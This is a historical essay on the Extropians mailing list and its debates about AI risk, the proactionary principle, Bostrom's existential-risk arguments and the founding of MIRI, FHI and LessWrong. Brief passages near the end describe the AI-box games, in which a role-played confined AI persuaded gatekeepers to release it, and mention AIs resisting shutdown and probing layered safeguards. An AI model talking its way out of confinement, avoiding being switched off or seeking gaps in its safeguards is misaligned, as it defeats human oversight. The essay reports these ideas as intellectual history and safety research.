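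Yudkowsky also kept asking Leitl for a concrete alternative. In an online chat, Leitl had once suggested that a small group of uploads could refrain from making themselves smarter while they scanned a few million other people. They would spread the copies across the solar system and only then lift the limit on intelligence. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that uploading would come before AI, and wrote that he would have considered the choice between them a strawman if Leitl had not been advocating it. Leitl now said he had no specific scenario.

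Yudkowsky and Leitl also disagreed about enforcement by machines. Yudkowsky had described a possible future in which a friendly superintelligence controls all hardware and prevents violence. He saw little moral difference between a machine that stops a gun from firing and a law that threatens the gunman with prison, though he thought the machine would work better. Leitl was ready to bomb laboratories, but he called absolute enforcement by a machine "intrinsically evil".

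Leitl also argued that he did not have to prove anything, because Yudkowsky was the one who wanted to do something extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky refused to play "burden-of-proof tennis", saying he could just as easily claim that Leitl wanted a new regulation and should have to justify it.

### The proactionary principle

More offered a general rule for such disputes that put the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions. The rule came out of the Vital Progress Summit, an online meeting that the Extropy Institute held in February 2004 in response to a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council. He directed the rule against the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain in some form.

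In *The Proactionary Principle*, More quoted two versions of the rival precautionary principle. The Wingspread Declaration calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not established scientifically", and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The milder Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only "serious or irreversible damage", and governments that signed it agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

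The first version of More's principle had seven clauses.

| Subject of the clause | More's rule | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | People who want a restriction must justify it | Wingspread puts the burden on the proponent of the activity; the quoted part of Rio assigns no burden |
| Evidence | Use available science, not popular perception, and allow for common biases | Uncertain science can be enough for precautions |
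| Known and hypothetical threats | Deal with proven threats first | A threat can justify action before anyone has proved it |
| Natural and technological risks | Judge both in the same way, and count the benefits of technology | Wingspread concerns risks from human activities |
| Costs of restriction | Count lost opportunities and the risks of substitutes | Rio requires cost-effective measures; Wingspread mentions no costs |
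| When to restrict | Only when harm is both probable and severe, and then in proportion; discount harms people can adapt to | Rio requires serious or irreversible damage; Wingspread requires only a threat of harm |
| Priorities | Put human life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain before less certain, and irreversible harm before temporary harm | Neither quoted passage ranks threats |

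Max More thought supporters of the precautionary principle always imagined the worst case, neglected established dangers, assumed that restrictions do no harm, ignored the benefits of technology, shifted the burden of proof unfairly, and bypassed the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause. He claimed that if earlier generations had applied the principle widely, people would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

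Most of these complaints fit Wingspread better than Rio, which covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. More also quoted an "alternative formulation" that would forbid any new technology until someone proved it harmless. He did not name anyone who had proposed it, and neither declaration requires such proof. But he was right that restrictions can kill people too, and Wingspread gives officials no reason to count those deaths.

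More kept revising the text. In version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he announced nine component principles but listed ten. The additions included openness to everyone affected and a date for reconsidering each decision. In November, he sent the mailing list an almost final draft (More 2005, *The Proactionary Principle*) and said he was halfway through a book on the subject. The new draft included a clause on respecting people's different values, but the burden of proof stayed the same throughout these revisions.

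### A drug that comes three years late

A made-up example shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose a new heart drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and further tests would take three years. If the drug is safe, waiting costs 30,000 lives. If it has a hidden defect, releasing it now would cause 50,000 more deaths than it prevents before doctors notice. The tests would certainly reveal the defect. Let *q* be the probability that there is one:

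- expected deaths from releasing the drug now = 50,000 × *q*
- expected deaths from waiting = 30,000 × (1 − *q*)

The expected deaths from releasing the drug and from waiting are equal when *q* is 37.5 per cent. If *q* is 10 per cent, releasing the drug would lead to 5,000 expected deaths and waiting would lead to 27,000.

Under the Wingspread rule, patients go without the drug until the manufacturer shows that it is safe. Under More's rule, a regulator who wants to delay the drug has to show that the delay would do more good than harm, which here means showing that *q* is above 37.5 per cent. The evidence on a new technology is usually poor, and if nobody has enough to estimate *q*, the manufacturer loses under the Wingspread rule and the regulator loses under More's.

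Other options fall between release and delay. Doctors could give the drug to the sickest patients while tests continue, which would save some lives and limit the damage from a defect. In the 2005 versions, More asked decision makers to consider all reasonable alternatives.

### When nobody can withdraw the product

The drug suits More's approach because doctors can stop prescribing it. He wanted people to learn "by acting", and to handle bad side effects by compensating victims and repairing the damage. That works only if somebody survives to do so. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) also notes that the people who gain from acting early may not be the ones who suffer. For example, companies profit from fossil fuels while others suffer some of the harm from the pollution.

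More did mention irreversible harm. One clause of his November 2005 draft ranks immediate threats above distant ones, proven threats above hypothetical ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible effects above temporary ones. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence was then distant, hypothetical and uncertain, but it would also have been irreversible, and More did not explain how to weigh these criteria against each other.

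He also wanted people to choose the measure with the highest expected value, which can conflict with his preference for prioritizing more certain threats. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people equals eight million expected deaths, which outranks many proven dangers by that standard.

The futurist David Wood raised this problem after More published an essay on AI risk in 2023. Wood's *The rise of AI* (2023) distinguished local "harm" from global "ruin". He agreed that people should often allow mistakes that cause harm and learn from them, but wanted much more investigation before anyone risked ruin. He thought More had left out the option of investigating further by treating the choice as either stopping AI or rushing ahead.

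More replied in the comments that he had never opposed all caution. He began from a presumption in favour of innovation, but wanted to hold the makers and users of AI responsible through liability law, product recalls and insurance. Some of these measures would slow development. But he opposed a central department of AI. He thought such agencies nearly always regulate badly, because of their own incentives and because the industries they oversee tend to capture them. He gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example.

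His doubts about central agencies should be taken seriously. More (2006) had also argued that terrorists would not submit their devices to a regulator, and that a global body might impose the strictest country's policy on everyone. But liability works badly even for disasters that people survive. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, even if it does a hundred times as much damage.

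Wood also objected to More's way of estimating the danger. More had borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, among them that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If each condition independently has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is only 0.4 per cent. Wood answered that AI can go wrong in many ways, including design flaws, hacking and unexpected interactions between systems, so people should add up the risks.

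Multiplying probabilities makes sense along a single route to disaster, and adding them is roughly right across separate routes. Five independent routes with a 2 per cent chance each give a total risk of nearly 10 per cent. The eight conditions are unlikely to be independent, since an AI that can improve itself may well be harder to control and better at deception. More admitted that he had felt uneasy about multiplying and had ended up using his own list of obstacles to disaster instead. He agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but stood by his approach for the scenario in which AI kills everyone.

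### The debate of January 2026

More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky discussed these questions online on 9 January 2026. In her invitation in *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) called them longtime friends and promised "better questions—not reassurances".

The written accounts come mostly from one side. The writer for Mindplex said he was in the "hardline pro-AI camp", and Vita-More accused Yudkowsky on her Human+ AI Project page of treating speculation as prediction. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary of the recording, but it matches Mindplex's account of the main positions.

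Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about countries that built AI despite an agreement. He imagined that the United States and China had a treaty and North Korea broke it. The two powers would bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they would fear AI more than nuclear war. According to Mindplex, he would count the bombing as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war.

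Sandberg took treaties seriously and thought even dull bureaucratic documents could change how governments behave. He doubted that inspectors could track AI the way they track nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons require huge enrichment plants while AI is becoming smaller and more efficient. In 2000, CYMM had made a similar point about students in dormitories.

Sandberg favoured what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard has holes but several layers together stop most accidents. If four independent safeguards each miss one danger in ten, only one in 10,000 gets through all four. But across 10,000 dangers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through, and a clever machine might search for places where the holes line up. Sandberg conceded that the layers would fail eventually, but for him the practical question was whether people could build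 enough of them.

Yudkowsky did not think that reading an AI's internal workings would be enough against a superintelligence. He compared it to playing a game against an alien after learning to read its mind. Mind reading helps, but the alien is smarter and keeps getting smarter.

More repeated his argument from 2000 that delay harms people. He said that everyone is dying of ageing and that advanced AI might help. He also feared that only an authoritarian world government could stop AI, and he saw no reason why many AIs with different training would all turn against people.

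About 60 million people die each year out of roughly eight billion, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, but it would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. So More's argument from ageing works against delays that barely improve safety, but not against one that substantially reduces a large risk.

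More's own forecasts also weaken his argument that a pause would lead to deaths. In a conversation with Giulio Prisco, reported on Prisco's site Turing Church, he doubted that current language models would soon lead to superintelligence or solve ageing. If he is right, pausing their development would lead to fewer deaths than he suggests, though it would also prevent less danger.

The positions had shifted since the early 2000s, mainly because of Yudkowsky.

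| Person | 2000–2004 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leitl | Bans, severe penalties and bombing as a last resort | Not on the panel |
| Yudkowsky | Trust the engineers and avoid coercion | A treaty backed by the bombing of data centres |
| More | Relinquishment would fail and cost lives | Delay costs lives, and a ban needs authoritarian control |
| Sandberg | Spoke on a 2001 panel about making superintelligence friendly | Many imperfect safeguards; treaties can help |
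| Vita-More | Organised opposition to restrictions on biotechnology | Cooperate and merge with AI |

Yudkowsky told the others that they differed in predictions and not in values. That fits most of the discussion, since none of them wanted AI to wipe out humanity. It fits More's 2000 essay less well, because he had written that survival alone was not enough and that he and Joy disagreed about basic values.

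Yudkowsky also came closer to Leitl on uploading. In 2026 he thought that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads might improve one of the group, watch the result and proceed carefully. He was more hopeful about this than about building an AI from scratch, because many people are already friendly and the other uploads could check whether the change had made the improved one less so. Leitl's 2002 plan had also begun with a small group of uploads who held back from making themselves smarter.

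## How did Nick Bostrom make extinction risk an academic subject?

Nick Bostrom used the term "existential risks" for disasters that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and he argued that preventing them should come before almost everything else. He had joined the Extropians list in the 1990s and shared its members' hope for a vast posthuman future. But he reasoned that the larger this future might be, the worse losing it would be, so he put safety ahead of faster technological progress.

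The philosopher John Leslie wrote about extinction before Bostrom did, in his 1996 book *The End of the World*. Bostrom praised and cited the book, but he defined the subject more broadly and turned it into a guide for policy.

### A respectable transhumanism

According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a chapter of a book about people who try to prevent catastrophes, Bostrom studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI in Gothenburg, and later physics and computational neuroscience. By 1997 he was at the London School of Economics. That October he told the list about a new website for academic writing on transhumanism. His message, *Foundations of Transhumanism* (Bostrom 1997), said that a student wanting to write a master's thesis on the subject would struggle to convince her professors that it was more than science fiction. Several people with this problem had written to him.

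Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, then founded the World Transhumanist Association. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes 2002) dates it to 1997, but Bostrom told the list about it on 2 February 1998 (*Announcement*, Bostrom 1998), and the mission statement also gives 1998. The association aimed to make transhumanism "a mainstream academic discipline" and to inform the public about the risks and benefits of new technologies. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005) adds that it was meant for transhumanists of all political views. Bostrom also wanted to escape the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. A list member had made the same charge against Yudkowsky's Singularity in 1996.

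The association was less libertarian than the Extropy Institute, but many of the same people took part. Robin Hanson published in the association's journal and Hal Finney joined the editorial board, according to *WTA Update 2*, an October 1998 message. Hughes described the extropians' first reaction as tense, though their institute later affiliated with the association.

Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eugen Leitl commented on the association's statement of principles. One clause of the March 1998 draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, describes two possible tragedies. People might lose enormous benefits through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", or intelligent life might go extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. The draft does not rank the two, and another clause favors openness over bans. The 2009 version, which Bostrom reprinted,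 omits the complaint about technophobia and lists reducing existential risks among the "urgent priorities" that should be "heavily funded".

Bostrom's emphasis had changed much earlier. In his 1998 essay *What is Transhumanism?*, he listed the extinction of intelligent life among the things technology might bring, alongside longer lifespans and the growth of the internet. In a September 2001 postscript, he wrote that he now paid more attention to obstacles and downsides, and that planning to minimize the risks was "a central concern".

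### What counts as an existential risk

In April 2001 Bostrom presented a paper on these risks at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had co-founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology. On 12 May Bostrom, who was by then teaching at Yale, sent the Extropians list a link to a written version. The paper came out in 2002 in the World Transhumanist Association's own journal, newly renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom thanked anonymous referees, but publication there is not evidence that academics outside the movement had accepted the subject.

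In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a disaster "endurable" if people can recover from it or learn to live with it, and "terminal" if it kills its victims or permanently cripples their lives.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
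| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A comfortable world that could never develop beyond its present state might qualify, even if nobody died early, while a world war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if humanity eventually recovered. The definition refers to intelligent life rather than human beings, so the replacement of humans by posthuman descendants does not count as a disaster in itself.

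Bostrom gave several reasons for treating these risks separately. People usually learn to handle dangers by trial and error, but nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. Prevention is also a public good, because a country that pays for it protects everyone else too. Each country is tempted to leave the cost to others, and markets will probably provide too little of it. Both points conflict with More's approach of letting people learn by acting and leaving society as a whole unplanned.

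Bostrom judged risk by what people knew at the time. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it was impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule it out. He considered this way of judging risk the sensible core of the precautionary principle, and thought that stronger versions, such as fixed rules about the burden of proof, could easily become too simple.

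Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and added that even a 1 per cent risk would deserve serious attention.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper".

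| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Nanotechnology used as a weapon, nuclear war, an engineered virus |
| Crunch | People survive but never reach a posthuman condition | Civilization collapses after using up the easily available resources; a world government stops progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arrives but contains very little of what is desirable | One uploaded person takes over; a superintelligence carries out faulty goals |
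| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses what people value | Competition eliminates everything that is not useful for competing |

AI was not yet Bostrom's main worry. He listed the bangs roughly in order of probability, and a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth out of eleven. The top three were, in order, the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that someone might shut down. His example of a badly programmed superintelligence was much like Yudkowsky's machine that converts the solar system into computer parts, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for more analysis. He now took the danger of unintended values more seriously than he had in the mailing list's 1998 discussion.

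The crunches include "dysgenic" pressures, which might make humanity less intelligent if less gifted people have more children. Bostrom discounted this because IQ scores had been rising and human evolution is too slow to matter before other changes overtake it.

The whimper caused by competition is the class most at odds with the extropian belief in spontaneous order. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people. Those that spent resources on play, art or anything else unproductive would have less left for making copies. If property rights were perfectly secure, these minds would only own a shrinking share of the universe. If not, more efficient competitors, which might not even be conscious, might wipe them out.

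No single society could prevent this by protecting its less productive members, because other societies would outgrow it. Bostrom thought the only solution might be what he called a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He based part of the argument on the work of Hanson and Sasha Chislenko, both from the extropian circle, but reached a conclusion that More had written his principles to oppose.

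### Choosing what to build first

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, by which he meant any outcome without an existential disaster. If one policy has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a decent future and another a 70 per cent chance of leading to a magnificent one, the rule favours the first.

He distinguished this from choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risks are beyond anyone's control, so the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does. A person who cared only about the worst case would therefore have no reason to prevent disasters and might as well enjoy themselves.

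Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently stop a profitable technology, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He used the term "differential technological development" for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines come before engineered viruses and defences against nanotechnology weapons come before the weapons themselves.

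He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could help them survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Suppose that each technology carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, but that a superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5 per cent. The chance of surviving both is then:

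- superintelligence first: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 per cent
- nanotechnology first: 0.80 × 0.80 = 64 per cent

This assumes that the risk from superintelligence stays the same however long people wait. If the extra time let researchers reduce that risk to less than 5 per cent, building nanotechnology first would be better. Yudkowsky had made a similar case for haste in 1999, so in 2002 both men feared a badly designed superintelligence but still wanted superintelligence to be built soon.

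Bostrom also supported using force as a last resort. He imagined that some countries refused to join an agreement to control machines that could build dangerous nanorobots. If persuasion failed, he thought other countries should attack, because going ahead without controls would itself be an act of aggression. In a post to the list seven months before Bostrom presented the paper, Leitl had proposed bombing AI laboratories. The proposals are similar, but Bostrom did not cite Leitl, and his example concerned nanotechnology.

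### What he took from the extropians

The paper's acknowledgements and references are direct evidence of extropian influence. Bostrom thanked Hanson; Curt Adams, who had defended More's optimism on the list; and Brian Atkins, who was paying for Yudkowsky's institute. Eight of the 104 references are to work by Hanson. Two of these, his 1994 article on uploading and the 1998 discussion of the Singularity, appeared in *Extropy* or its online successor. Bostrom also cited Yudkowsky, Chislenko, Drexler, Moravec and Vinge.

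The extropians supplied much of Bostrom's material on future technologies, but he had other sources too. He thanked Leslie for comments and had discussed the paper with Bill Joy and the philosopher Peter Singer. The references include Thomas Schelling on nuclear strategy and a good deal of psychological research on how people judge risks.

Bostrom defined existential disaster partly by the extropian goal of becoming posthuman. He counted "technological arrest", a permanent failure to reach that goal, as such a disaster, so by his definition giving up technology could not make people safe. In a footnote, he also considered a version of More's complaint that ageing is a slow extinction. He wrote that if a good future has to include many of the people now alive, the 150,000 deaths that occur every day are part of a disaster already under way. He left open whether a good future has to include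 them.

People who do not want a posthuman future have no reason to accept that half of the definition, but they can still worry about extinction. Some transhumanists disliked Bostrom's idea for the opposite reason. In 2015 the sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, called it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treated risk as a threat.

### The price of delay

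In *Astronomical Waste*, published in the established philosophy journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom (2003) worked out the implications for the speed of progress. He began with an argument for haste that any extropian might have made. Stars are burning with their energy unused, and each year of delay in settling space means the loss of happy lives that could have been lived.

He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

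| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| What each star could support | 10⁴² computer operations per second | 10¹⁰ people |
| What each mind needs | 10¹⁷ operations per second | – |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10²⁹ | More than 10¹³ |

The last row is based on a lifespan of a century, or about three billion seconds. Dividing 10³⁸ by that figure gives roughly 3 × 10²⁸, which Bostrom rounded up.

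These numbers seem to make speed more important than anything else. But a delay only postpones the future, while extinction cancels it. Suppose the future would last *T* years once it began, and has a probability *p* of happening at all. Its expected length is then *p* × *T*. If people wait *D* years in order to raise the probability by one percentage point, the expected length becomes (*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *D*). The two are equal when

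*D* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01)

If *T* is a billion years and *p* is 99 per cent, *D* is 10 million years. If *p* is 50 per cent, *D* is nearly 20 million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom states that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point.

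This comparison depends heavily on how long the future lasts, but not on whether anyone can simulate a mind, because the number of people cancels out. If civilization faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it would survive for about 10,000 years on average, and a one-off reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of only about 100 years. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if the danger eventually becomes very small, perhaps because people have spread to many stars.

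It also requires that happiness in the distant future count as much as happiness today. If the value of happiness fell by 1 per cent for each year of waiting, the same reduction in risk would justify only one or two years of delay. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because they see no reason why a person's date of birth should make their suffering matter less.

Even if all the assumptions are right, Bostrom showed only how much a reduction in risk is worth, not whether a particular delay would reduce the risk.

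### Can future people outweigh everyone alive?

Many people object that such calculations let enormous hypothetical populations outweigh the interests of everyone now living. If a population of 10²³ biological people, Bostrom's lower figure, lasted a billion years and each person lived for a century, there would be 10³⁰ lives in total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the present population of the Earth. But nobody could tell whether a project had lowered the risk by that much or had raised it. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, as does the case for cryonics.

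Bostrom gave a partial answer in the 2002 paper, where he called maxipok a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral goals. This answer works for people who also believe in rights or special duties to those now alive, but not for strict utilitarians. Bostrom wrote a year later that their "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

Another reply is to give no weight to people who might never exist, a "person-affecting" view that Bostrom considered in the second paper. On that view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut short about six billion lives by an average of 40 years. He thought preventing it would still be very important, but comparable to fighting poverty and disease.

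Bostrom then argued that there might be at least a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to enjoy the posthuman future, perhaps for billions of years. If so, they have a great deal to lose both from extinction and from dying of old age before the technology arrives. People who hold the person-affecting view must therefore balance safety against speed, while a utilitarian who counts all possible people should always choose safety. More's argument that delay causes deaths is much stronger on the person-affecting view.

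The best reply counts only people who are alive now. If the risk of extinction in the coming decades is several per cent or more, lowering it by one percentage point would save, in expectation, about 80 million of the world's eight billion people. That would justify a large effort. But the argument requires good reasons to think that the risk is that high and that the effort would reduce it, and Bostrom's estimate of 25 per cent was only a personal judgement.

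Later writers mostly remembered the case for safety. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they usually use the phrase to mean what humanity would lose by failing to expand into space, although Bostrom coined it for the loss caused by delay. They often cite it to support longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks.

### From *Superintelligence* to the case for moving faster

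Bostrom moved to Oxford by 2003 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. According to Ough, he was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general when the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It became *Superintelligence* (2014). There he argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, developing the objection he had made to Yudkowsky on the list in 1998. He added that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so people would need to solve the control problem before building such a machine.

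The book was a bestseller and brought the argument to many readers outside philosophy. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. A month later Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, noted that the book had quickly linked Bostrom's name to worries about AI, although he was interested in anything that might become an existential risk.

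Since then Bostrom has paid more attention to what people would gain from superintelligence. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he asked what would give life meaning if technology had solved every practical problem. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper, he returned to the person-affecting view and asked when people now alive should want superintelligence to be built. He compared building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

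This view favours speed because someone who expects to live another 40 years, but would live 1,000 if superintelligence went well, gains on average even if there is a 95 per cent chance that it kills everyone. A 5 per cent chance of 1,000 years is worth 50 years on average, which is more than 40. Waiting may still be better if it improves the odds quickly enough. Bostrom concluded that on many assumptions the best course is to develop the technology fast and then pause briefly before using it fully. He reached this result by leaving out people not yet born, whose numbers had been decisive in his 2003 argument. It brings him much closer to More's view that people die because of delay.

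## Which AI safety groups and AI companies grew out of the list?

The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, came directly out of the Extropians list, where two of its founders met. People from the list also started the Future of Humanity Institute and the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. DeepMind's link to the list is less direct. One of its founders had worked for people in the extropian circle, and it found its first large investor at the Singularity Institute's conference. OpenAI and Anthropic have weaker links. Their founders knew the warnings about superintelligence, but no prominent extropian helped to start either company, and some of their early money came through effective altruism, a movement with separate origins.

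### A list for tycoons

In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, invited the extropians to join a private email list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He called the Extropians list "the original parent" and repeated complaints that its members seldom discussed what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do anything, and that too many of their posts were poor.

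The new list excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future was desirable, which people could still discuss on the extropians' list. Yudkowsky approved each member himself. He thought Singularitarians had more brains than money, so he would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. He hoped the list would bring researchers and poor enthusiasts together with the "vaguely altruistic Internet tycoon".

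Yudkowsky had a practical reason to ask the extropians that September how their institute had begun. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he added, and ten months later he had his own non-profit.

In between he started SL4, a list for discussing superintelligence and existential risk. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had made up to rate how startling ideas about the future are. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. By 12 March a subscriber had passed on a newspaper report of Bill Joy's warning.

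SL4 stayed close to the extropians list it grew out of, and held its first online chat in February 2002 on a server that the Extropy Institute lent it. But Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and said it was meant more for advanced topics than for going over the basics again.

Its members also tested Vinge's claim that a superhuman machine would talk its way out of confinement. In March 2002 Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in a text conversation, and Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper who was supposed to keep it locked up. Russell let it out, as did David McFadzean in July and Carl Shulman in 2005. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them. Three games with nothing real at stake are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that a gatekeeper's resolve is not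 a reliable way to keep an AI confined.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The two men had met on the Extropians list after several years as members, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), an early copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute. The Atkinses provided the first money.

The Singularity Institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said the new charity was beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". It was small, and most of its donors were transhumanists and futurists. A 2004 appeal raised $35,000 in three months. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its supporters already lived.

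The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from speeding up AI to managing its risks in 2005, according to a later encyclopedia article of the same name. The missions the institute reported on its tax forms changed more slowly, as the collection in Timelines shows.

| From | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | Develop safe, self-modifying general AI, and foster a community of researchers |
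| 2010 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technologies |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, publicity and advice, and build one "as necessary" |

The institute also paid other people to build AI. In 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's open-source project for a general AI. Goertzel was the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010. The institute did not concentrate on mathematical research into Friendly AI until 2013, the year it took the name MIRI.

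### Why Yudkowsky wrote about human error

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. He had recently concluded that his own clever arguments had led him to design a machine that would have killed everyone. Anyone working on such a machine would have to notice mistakes like his beforehand.

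His "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning", published that year, was a model for the book. It teaches Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should change a belief, with an example about breast cancer. In the example, 1 per cent of women screened have cancer. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. So a woman who tests positive has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or 7.8 per cent. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is.

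Readers could enjoy this without caring about superintelligence, and Yudkowsky soon had a much larger audience for it. In November 2006 Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays, later called the Sequences, on errors of reasoning. In February 2009 he used them as the first material for LessWrong, a site where anyone could write.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both came from the Extropians list, and in 2008 they continued their old argument about takeoff on Hanson's blog. They left the Extropian Principles behind, so a newcomer did not have to admire free markets or want to live forever. The Sequences also began with the basics, which SL4 had avoided. Wei Dai, another old connection, had founded the everything-list, a forum on the idea that all possible universes exist. After the Singularity Institute invited him to a small workshop on decision theory,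 he reported in *everything-list and the Singularity* that many of the institute's people had followed his list for years.

The institute described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. In 2010 Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel published online in which Harry investigates magic by experiment. About a quarter of the LessWrong users in a 2013 survey had found the site through the story, and several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute that way. People who arrived through psychology or fan fiction could come to fear superintelligence without ever having heard of extropy.

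### An institute at Oxford

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied the same subject at a university from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Bostrom hired Anders Sandberg, whose list of talks on the FHI website includes two at Extropy Institute conferences. One was "Friendly Superintelligence", at Extro 5 in 2001. Hanson was an FHI research associate, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the book MIRI made from their 2008 exchange.

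The two institutes were connected from the start, since Bostrom had joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board in October 2004. But the Oxford institute never planned to build an AI. It studied many kinds of catastrophe, and its researchers published in academic journals. Sandberg, who had spoken to extropians in a San Jose hotel, later attended the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where AI researchers signed an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial".

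### Peter Thiel's money

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the kind of tycoon Yudkowsky had hoped for in 1999. From December 2005 to February 2006 he matched gifts to the Singularity Institute's fundraising appeal up to $100,000, and he joined its advisory board before the appeal ended. The institute's dated records contain no account of how he met Yudkowsky, but its move to Silicon Valley ten months before the appeal had at least put them in the same place.

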